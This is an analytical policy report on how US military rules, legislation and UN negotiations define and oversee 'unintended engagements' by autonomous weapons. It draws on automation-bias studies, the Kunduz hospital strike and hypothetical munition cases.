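When a weapon needs senior review, three officials have to approve it before formal development and three before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. These officials settle in advance part of what will count as intended, because the Department of Defense ties each approval to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets and surroundings. An investigator can therefore check later whether a munition approved for open desert was searching for radars in a port city.

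These officials see only the weapons that someone sends them. The directive tells the military services to submit any weapon that needs review and calls for a written record when a weapon is exempt, but it does not specify who decides whether a weapon needs review. A working group of Pentagon offices can advise, but only when a service asks. So the service that wants the weapon first decides whether anyone above it will review the weapon. Human Rights Watch asked for clarity on this point in 2023. It noted that the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review by 2019, and that a Pentagon official would not say in January 2023 whether any had since.

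The testers know most about how the weapon behaves. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met the standard, but the senior officials alone decide what to do about it. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, according to Liang.

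A bill from U.S. Senator Kelly would give the same office much more power. Before anyone could field a weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision, a separate team would have to test it by trying to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and the director would then have to certify it. The director would also have to confirm that the weapon had passed new tests after any significant software update. This would be a large job for the office's 46 people because companies often retrain their models.

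Lawyers review each weapon before development and again before fielding, but they judge whether it is lawful, not whether its conduct was unintended. A lawyer can find a munition lawful while knowing that it will sometimes hit the wrong thing. Lawyers' influence on commanders may also have weakened. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks to the president's orders.

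### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Once the weapon is in use, the person with the best view of the target often knows little about the reason for attacking it. The commander knows the reason but may depend on others' reports. An automatic monitor reacts faster than either, but only to conditions it was programmed to detect, so the operator is relied on to notice mistakes it misses.

The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would increase that reliance. The Pentagon's governability principle requires AI systems to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The bill instead requires the Pentagon to deploy them so that *human operators* retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors.

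Operators may not manage this, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call "automation bias". In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, about 65 percent of responses followed the recommendation.

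Michael Horowitz, who had presented the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn studied a military version of the problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias leveled off among people who knew the most. Results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

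The study is a reason to worry about the directive's requirement that the services certify operators as trained, because an operator with a week's instruction could be in the group that trusts the machine too readily. It compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it doesn't prove that a short course on AI makes operators worse.

Later work found that people deferred even to worthless advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide in a simulation whether to fire a drone's missile at targets that were either enemies or civilian allies. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and their final choices only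 about half the time. The participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, though the researchers tried to make them take the decision seriously.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and argues that the services' different approaches to training and doctrine affected how far crews relied on similar machines. A House bill sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican would instead have commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A separate source would help far more than a second person looking at the same screen. The bill's other main rule is looser, because it would subject intentional lethal use to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Read literally,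 this would allow oversight alone, which automation bias weakens.

An operator's silence is poor evidence that a strike was intended. If operators object to four out of ten unintended strikes, a force that records a strike as intended whenever the operator doesn't object will misclassify the other six.

### When the operator halts a strike the commander intended

A captain sends a loitering munition to destroy an air-defense launcher in a truck yard. She knows from intercepted radio messages that a dozen enemy soldiers will be reloading it, and she wants the strike to go ahead with them present. The sergeant operating the munition is not cleared to see the messages. Fifteen seconds before impact, he sees a dozen people carrying crates, mistakes them for aid workers unloading a truck, and concludes that the munition has picked the wrong vehicle. He breaks off the attack, and the launcher drives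 away.

There was no unintended engagement, since the munition hit nobody. It is harder to say whether there was a *failure*, because the directive counts an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function but does not specify whose perception matters. The munition was working perfectly, and the captain perceived no loss of function, but the sergeant did.

The perception that counts should be that of the person who has to act at that moment. If anyone's perception were enough, a good strike could be deemed a failure because of a rumor among people who had never seen the munition. The sergeant had 15 seconds, and he would have had to spend them persuading the captain if only her perception counted. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon supports this view, because it provides for operators to end engagements "in the event of a weapon system failure", and they can only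 respond to failures they perceive.

Under this reading, a designer could respond to the directive's requirement to minimize failures by showing operators fewer warnings, which would reduce the number of *perceived* failures. The directive also requires "transparent feedback on system status", which should rule that out, but a program manager who wants to report few failures may still prefer a display with fewer warnings.

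The phrase "commanders or operators did not intend" gives an absurd result in a second version of the story if it covers any engagement that either of them did not intend. Suppose the sergeant is too slow to stop the munition, and it destroys the launcher and kills the twelve soldiers, as the captain intended. The captain's successful strike would then count as an accident, because the sergeant was trying to stop an attack on people he believed were aid workers. The same reading worked well for the operator who misheard an order and attacked trucks.

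A better question is who had the authority to choose the target. The captain chose the launcher, knowing who would be there, so whether the strike was intended depends on her intention. Had she told the sergeant to attack whatever launcher he found, she would have left the choice of launcher to him, and his intention would count too, within the limits she had set. On this view, the sergeant's objection is evidence, often good evidence, that something may be wrong, but it does not make the strike unintended.

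More people should have the authority to stop a strike than to classify it. Suppose the captain and the sergeant each independently notice 60 percent of unintended strikes and wrongly object to 5 percent of sound ones.

| Rule | Unintended strikes stopped | Sound strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Only one particular person can stop a strike | 60% | 5% |
| Either can stop a strike | 84% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 36% | 0.25% |

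For a munition far from friendly troops, it is clearly best to let either of them stop it, because the captain can send another once she has explained the intercept. During a missile raid, a ship's captain could reasonably allow no one else to stop a gun. The figures also make any two-person rule look better than it is, because colleagues who look at the same picture tend to make the same mistake.

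It is unclear whether the sergeant broke the law. American military law punishes willful disobedience of a lawful order, but acting on an honest belief that the munition was attacking the wrong target is very different from defiance. Much depends on how much discretion his standing orders gave him. If the captain explains herself and orders a second strike, he must carry it out unless the order is clearly unlawful, such as an order to attack people he knows are aid workers.

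Kelly's bill would not settle who decides that a weapon's conduct was unintended. It protects operators from reprisal when they report concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls, but it does not mention operators who act on those concerns. It repeats the directive's ambiguity by defining "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of "a human commander or operator" to exercise informed agency. Its reporting rules are clearer because they mention only the commander's intent.

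### Vendors and the chain of command

The company that built the software may understand a fault before the military does. If the designer's purpose helps to determine what counts as unintended behavior, the company is also a natural judge of it. But NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, took away the company's power to act on that judgment. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

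The sentence is grammatically ambiguous. If the words about knowledge and approval apply only to modifying a system, a vendor could never have an off switch, even if the Pentagon wanted it to. If they apply to the whole list, a vendor could shut a system down with the government's approval. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, takes the broader reading.

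There is a good case for the clause, because a company that can switch off a ship's defenses from an office in California could do it by mistake, under pressure from a foreign government, or because it disapproves of the war. It would also be deciding without knowing what was flying toward the ship. The drawback is that a vendor who discovers that its latest version misclassifies ambulances as command vehicles can only warn the government and wait. A contract could require that warning within the hour and name an officer with the power to act on it.

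The clause arose from the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional the month before. Nguyen notes that the clause establishes who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do.

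NSPM-11 places that control in the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Horowitz welcomes its emphasis on commanders' responsibility for using AI appropriately, though he questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The accountability clause is narrower than his summary suggests. It makes commanders answer for "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before it are about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken attacks. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from malfunctions, but never uses the term, although the classified annex might.

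The memorandum also does not specify whose purposes a weapon must serve. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". Nguyen takes these objectives to mean the commander's intent, which is the natural reading for a weapon.

### What a reasonable commander would have concluded

The legal test for a commander's decision is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so that hindsight does not decide the case. The rule is often traced to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, though they hardly did. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948, reasoning that he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from the conditions as they appeared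 to him.

Later courts have required more than honesty. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal, in its judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". A judge following this approach first establishes what the commander knew and could have learned in the time available, so a commander who never looked at the screen can't plead ignorance of what it showed. The judge then asks what a competent officer would have concluded from that information.

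The sergeant at the truck yard would probably pass this test even though he was mistaken, because nobody had told him about the intercept. Any blame would more likely fall on whoever decided that the weapon's operator did not need to know what his commander knew.

The standard judges people. As the Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns showed, it does not determine whether an engagement was unintended.

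Autonomous weapons make the standard harder to apply, because the decision a judge has to examine may be the launch, hours before the strike. The relevant information is then test results and error rates instead of a picture of the target, and there is still little agreement on how well a reasonable commander should understand them. The experiments on automation bias add another problem. If most people would have gone along with the machine, a court may treat a commander who did so as reasonable just because the behavior was common. It would be better to compare the commander with an officer who has learned about the bias and guards against it.

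### Kunduz

After American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the American military itself judged whether the attack was intended. People aimed the guns, so the engagement was not autonomous, but an investigation of an autonomous engagement would face the same problems if a force were judging its own intentions.

Early on October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a trauma center run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The first American statement said that a strike on people threatening American forces might have caused "collateral damage" to a nearby medical facility. That was wrong, because the hospital was the building the crew had aimed at.

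The military's investigation, which U.S. Central Command released in redacted form in April 2016, found that Afghan forces had asked for help against a different building about 400 meters away, an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. The gunship took off early, without a full briefing or the list of sites it must not attack. Equipment failures in flight cut off its video and electronic messages. After a missile threat, the crew moved to a wider orbit, where the target's coordinates led their sights to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital.

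When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital. This was the opposite of automation bias, since people overruled a machine that was right. An operator with the power to override a weapon can also do so when the weapon is correct.

The "commanders or operators" in this case also had different intentions, which is unusual. The ground commander, who could not see either building, intended a strike on the intelligence headquarters. The aircrew intended to hit the building in their sights, which they believed was the same place. Neither intended to attack a hospital, so on any sensible reading this was an unintended engagement. Yet their own military had the information to prevent it. MSF had sent it the hospital's coordinates days earlier. The crew reported their target's coordinates to headquarters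 shortly before firing, but nobody there matched them to the list of protected sites. Twelve minutes into the attack, MSF reached an officer at Bagram Air Base by telephone, but headquarters understood the mistake only after the firing ended.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged no one with a crime.

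The investigators found violations of the law of war, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted only to protect the force. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, had also brought in generals from outside his command to lead the inquiry. But the legal outcome depended most on the finding about what the crew and their commanders knew, and the military held nearly all the evidence for it. The military also had an interest in that finding, because "unintended" spared its members the charge of a war crime and its government a much worse dispute.

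MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under Additional Protocol I. The commission offered its services but did not receive the consent it needed from the United States and Afghanistan. An outside panel might well have reached the same conclusion about the crew's knowledge, but people would have had more reason to believe it.

Kelly's bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection, "decision logic" and operators' actions. These records could show exactly which sensor reading led to a strike, but the force using the weapon would still hold them, along with the evidence of what its commander wanted.

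### Courts

Courts could judge a weapon's conduct independently, but American courts mostly decline to when the event is a military attack. Families of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because the law preserves the government's immunity for wartime combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the contractors. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. The government had linked the factory to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden, which the owners denied. The judges held that whether the attack was justified was a political question, outside their power to decide.

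A court-martial can examine a service member's intentions closely, but military authorities decide whether to bring charges. Victims can't use the directive to start a case themselves, because it is internal policy, and NSPM-11 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

### Congress

Congress can change the rules and the budget, but the reports it receives are mostly about policy. The Pentagon must notify it of changes to the directive and waivers of senior review, and must report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of these three requirements obliges the Pentagon to report a particular unintended engagement. Kelly's bill would come closer to doing so by requiring a central repository of incidents and a classified briefing on trends at least every six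 months.

Individual members of Congress can ask questions but can't compel answers. In his letter of June 12, 2026, Gallego asked Hegseth six questions and requested replies within two weeks. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for autonomous systems, has staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Another was how the department balances rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into causing friendly fire. Such manipulation would complicate any ruling on intent, because the enemy would have intended a result that the Americans did not.

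Other bills would make it easier to find the responsible person. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, provides for "accountable individuals" for each system that uses AI in decisions about force. Recording their names would help investigators, but it could also tempt a department to hold one officer responsible for everything the software did.

The most likely route into law is the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. The committee's text would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This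 would put the directive's vaguest phrase into law without specifying who decides what is appropriate.

The bill then ran into disputes that had little to do with autonomous weapons. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and that the House arranged to attach a voter-identification measure that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass. Senate Democrats had already blocked their own chamber's version. By September 18, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text, and the Senate might take part with only its committee's draft. The weapons provisions could still change or disappear in those talks.

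The Senate draft of the bill would authorize a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, but this part of the bill was apparently unsettled at the end of November. Vincent reports that a Pentagon memo of November 30 set a deadline of December 31 for conferring with Congress about such a command's powers. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Under the directive, the services submit weapons for senior review, so the command might gain a say in which weapons the senior officials see.

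### Other states

Under the Political Declaration, each endorsing state decides for itself whether its systems showed unintended behavior. If another state disagrees, the Declaration provides no panel or court to hear the dispute.

A state can sometimes go to court on other grounds. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled, so no international judge ever decided whether the crew's mistake was reasonable. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

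Allies also have influence, because they can restrict American forces' access, bases or overflight. Gallego warned that an incident could lead a host country to do this, and that enemies might provoke an incident for that reason. He asked whether, and how often, allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. A host government that first hears about a weapon after it has killed someone will have little reason to accept an American finding that the death was unintended.

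## Other ways to define the threshold

Both official phrases force people to work out what somebody intended. Other thresholds could avoid that question or make it easier to answer. Four candidates are:

- Leaving the parameters: conduct counts if it breaks a limit that people set before use, and nothing inside the limits ever counts.
- Unpredictable effects: conduct counts if it shows that people could not sufficiently foresee and limit what the weapon would do.
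- The reasonable commander: conduct counts if a reasonable commander, told of it in advance, would not have authorized it.
- Graded triggers: surprise calls for a report, doubt for a pause, and a wrong target for deactivation.

The test of unpredictable effects adapts published proposals by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a United Nations expert group. The other tests were constructed for comparison from parts of existing law and policy.

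The table applies all four definitions and the two official phrases to the five cases from the river crossing. The munitions took a surprising route to a command vehicle (A), destroyed an ambulance that had the same type of radio (B), followed a vehicle 200 meters past the boundary (C), hit a pump because of a type of error whose rate the commander had accepted (D), and circled over vehicles that had only switched off their radios (E).

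| Definition | A: route | B: ambulance | C: boundary | D: pump | E: quiet radios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | No | Yes | Depends on the reason for the boundary | Yes | No |
| Unintended behavior | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving the parameters | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unpredictable effects | No | Probably | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Reasonable commander | No | Yes | Depends on the reason for the boundary | Yes | Yes |
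| Graded triggers | Report | Deactivate | Pause | Deactivate | Report or pause |

The row for "unintended behavior" uses the best-supported reading, which compares conduct with the purpose behind the designer's specification.

None of the definitions would stop the munition in the ravine. They give different results for the vehicle past the boundary because some treat a limit as binding in itself and others depend on the reason for it. They also differ on the pump because, under some, the commander's acceptance of a risk settles the matter in advance. Case E did the most harm to the mission, but half the definitions miss it, or probably miss it, because the munitions attacked nothing and broke no limit.

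### Leaving the parameters

This test is close to the directive's terminate-or-ask rule, but it also excludes anything a weapon does within its limits, however bad the result.

The test assumes that a weapon cannot change the limits people set for it. A munition that learns in flight might learn that command vehicles tend to flee east, and extend its own square in that direction. It would never leave its parameters, because it would change them as it went. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft of December 2025, would have closed most of this loophole by asking states to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on September 1, described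 a later draft in stricter terms, as assuring that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

Türkiye took a position that resembles the other half of the test. According to a United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that one paragraph of the group's text does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human authorized beforehand. But Türkiye was describing what weapons may do, and a state that permits a kind of conduct can still regard a particular instance of it as a mistake.

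The test's main weakness is that looser limits produce better results on it. If the commander doubles the width of her square from 10 to 20 kilometers, she quadruples its area and, roughly, the number of ambulances inside it. The mission becomes more dangerous, but munitions are less likely to cross the boundary, so fewer events count under the test.

A defender could reply that software can apply this test in flight without guessing at anyone's purpose, and that nobody can reinterpret the result afterward. If ambulances turn out to carry the kind of radio the weapon targets, the commander can add a limit, such as requiring a camera to confirm the type of vehicle. This is a good reply about when a machine should stop itself but a poor one about when people should step in, because the commander would add the limit only after the weapon had hit an ambulance. Until the limit is added, an officer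 who has just seen such a strike has no grounds under this test to intervene.

### Unpredictable effects

In May 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in a way that prevents their effects from being sufficiently understood, predicted and explained. Its main concern was that such weapons would strike indiscriminately. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) still treats adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control.

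Because the proposal refers to "effects", it does not ban every surprising tactic. Engineers might be unable to explain why the munition in case A chose the ravine, but it destroyed a command vehicle, which was the effect the commander intended. The effects in case D were also predictable in the relevant sense, because the trials had shown how often such errors happened.

The ICRC proposed a rule about weapons and ways of using them, not about single events. To use it as a threshold for stopping a weapon, we must also assume that an unanticipated harmful effect is evidence that people did not understand the weapon well enough to use it there. The attack on the ambulance would then probably meet the threshold. It might not if the staff could have learned about the radio from an intelligence file, because they could then have predicted the effect.

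Predictability also has little to do with whether an effect is acceptable. Once the commander knows about the ambulances' radios, every further attack on an ambulance is predictable, so a test based on unpredictability would cover only the first attack. The best reply is that the law of war already forbids her to launch more munitions knowing this, and that the ICRC wants its ban to supplement existing law. That is a sound defense of the ban as part of a treaty, but it means unpredictability can't be the only reason to switch off a weapon.

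The ICRC's further proposals would not have protected the ambulance either. They include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature (ICRC 2026). A command vehicle is military by nature, and the munition misidentified the ambulance as one. The rule would matter more for a civilian truck that relays the enemy's messages. The enemy's use of the truck may make it a lawful target, but an autonomous weapon could not attack it because it is not military by nature.

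### Foresight in the UN text

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

The December 2025 draft would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Additional Protocol I already prohibits means of combat whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, so the main addition was the word "anticipated". Under another clause, states were to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

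This wording is looser than the ICRC's because nobody has to be able to explain what the weapon did. It is also stricter, because people must be able to limit the weapon's effects as well as foresee them. If a munition predictably chases vehicles wherever they go, people can foresee its effects but not limit them, so case C counts in the table. Case E probably doesn't count, because a munition that never attacks has no effects in attack.

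The draft also borrowed the phrase "unintended engagements" from the directive but did not define it. It called for states to provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training to reduce the risk of such engagements.

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists further versions dated June 5, July 7 and September 3, followed by the final report. The late changes weakened the requirement of foresight. When the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the September 3 version, he said it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the new text required only that the weapon "can be understood", according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

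*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats heavily rewrote the text in the last 15 hours of negotiations. They also removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that they removed a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

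EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the group adopted the result by consensus on September 4, 2026. Summarizing the result for delegates the following week, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

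An army could meet that requirement by issuing a manual, even if nobody read it. The staff at the river could have understood that their munitions would attack anything with a certain radio without knowing who else used that radio. The new wording is therefore a weaker threshold than the December draft. Anyone who relies on the group's text should quote the final report.

There is a case for the deletions, since some delegations had complained that the draft contained terms with no agreed meaning in the law of war, and Russia maintains that existing law is enough. The United States' objection to the substance is harder to explain. Its own directive requires tests to show that weapons "function as anticipated", and Tan cites the Post's observation that several of the directive's provisions resemble the deleted ones. The United States may have been willing to follow such rules itself but not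 to see them become the basis of a treaty.

### The November review conference

The group's report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Many governments wanted to start negotiating. Midway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument.

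*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a critic of the outcome, reports that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 both were gone.

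The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Russia and the United States can each veto the instrument, including any rule that weapons must have foreseeable effects. A group of states could agree on such a rule outside the CCW, but it would not bind countries that didn't join.

### The reasonable commander

The standard in existing law is whether a commander's decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. The reasonable-commander test instead applies to the *weapon's* conduct and assumes that the commander knows all the relevant facts. Whoever launched the munitions in case B may have acted reasonably, but no reasonable commander who knew about the ambulance would have authorized the attack on it. An investigator can therefore count the event without blaming anyone.

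The test usually gives the same answers as asking what the actual commander would have said, but it differs when that commander is reckless or cruel. If the commander at the river would have been happy to see the ambulance destroyed, its destruction matched her wishes, but a reasonable commander would still have refused. This difference is an advantage if the purpose is to protect other ambulances. It also means the test no longer measures what anyone intended, so it would need a name other than "unintended".

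Whether a case counts can depend on how the conduct is described. Case D counts if the conduct is described as an attack on a pump, as in the table, but not if it is described as a mission with a known error rate. The description should include the military purpose and any expected side effects. Otherwise, the test would count every window broken by a lawful attack on a nearby ammunition depot.

A more serious problem is that reasonable commanders disagree, and an operator with 15 seconds can't consult a panel of them. A force could partly solve this by asking officers in advance. During the expert group's session in September, the UN research institute UNIDIR ran four workshops in which delegates discussed realistic scenarios for the use of autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raise. A force could hold similar discussions about each new weapon and record where its officers agreed.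 The officers would probably not think of an ambulance with a command vehicle's radio, but if they all agreed that the weapon must never attack a medical vehicle, that would be enough to classify case B.

The officers would still disagree about some cases. They might split evenly over a civilian truck that relays military messages, for example. The force would then at least know before launch that it had to give a specific order about such trucks.

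### Graded triggers

Graded triggers let an operator act before establishing whether an event was unintended. They are based on the stopping rule for alarms, under which a brief pause can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of fault than deactivation would require. A single threshold either switches off many sound weapons, if it is low, or leaves many doubtful ones running, if it is high.

Parts of the scheme already exist or have been proposed. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI calls for automated alerts and the ability to return to a safer mode, and Senator Kelly's bill would require reports of unintended behavior. The UN draft of December 2025 would have required states to set up internal procedures to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. Those procedures would cover the ambulance case but not the case of the surprising route.

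Case E shows the value of the mildest response, a report. If someone had reported at half past five that the radios were silent and the vehicles intact, the commander could have delayed the crossing. Pausing munitions that are circling without attacking accomplishes little, and deactivating them even less. A report is also the right response to case A, because it lets an engineer check whether the route is safe to repeat.

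The scheme has three weaknesses in its simple form:

- The attack on the pump requires deactivation, although the commander had accepted that some errors of this kind would happen.
- A ship's crew would have to switch off their gun after one wrong target, even with missiles on the way.
- "Wrong target" brings back the question of what people intended.

The first two problems are fairly easy to fix. The rule could require only a report for a known kind of error until such errors became more frequent than the trials had predicted. When switching the gun off would endanger people, the rule could also let the crew restrict its fire instead.

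The last problem is harder to fix, but it matters less than it would under a single threshold, because people can report an engagement and pause the weapon before anyone has settled what was intended. Many wrong targets, such as an ambulance, are also obvious once someone looks, without any theory of intention. In difficult cases, such as the relay truck, people would pause the weapon and ask the commander.

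The exceptions make the rule longer, and operators may forget them under pressure. A crew that has to report every surprise may stop reading the reports. Software could log minor surprises and pass on only those that form a pattern, but someone would have to decide what counts as a pattern.

### Proposals to reword the directive

Published proposals for updating Directive 3000.09 have mostly concerned which systems it covers. A July 2026 essay in Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. It recommends that the Pentagon specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and that the directive address "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. The essay mentions unintended engagement once, in a list of weapons' vulnerabilities, and does not propose a new definition.

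Rewording "specific target group" could change how many engagements by semi-autonomous weapons count as unintended. If an operator may select "the enemy tanks in this valley", a munition that destroys the wrong tank there has still hit something the operator selected. If the operator must select a particular formation, the same strike may count as unintended.

Before the UN group adopted its report, the chair recorded that a similar phrase, "specific group of targets", means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. It does not mean a class of targets from which the weapon selects. This would exclude "any armored vehicle", but it doesn't quite settle the case of the scattered tanks, because people chose the formation but the drones would have to identify which tanks had belonged to it.

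The CSIS proposal to cover targeting software would apply the rules on unintended engagements to more systems without changing what counts as one. Human Rights Watch's objection to the words "against persons or objects" concerns the threshold, because restoring the 2012 phrase would again count harm to things that nobody had aimed at. It is unknown whether the Pentagon will adopt any of these changes. Tan reports that it had not published a new edition by late September, several weeks after the president's deadline.
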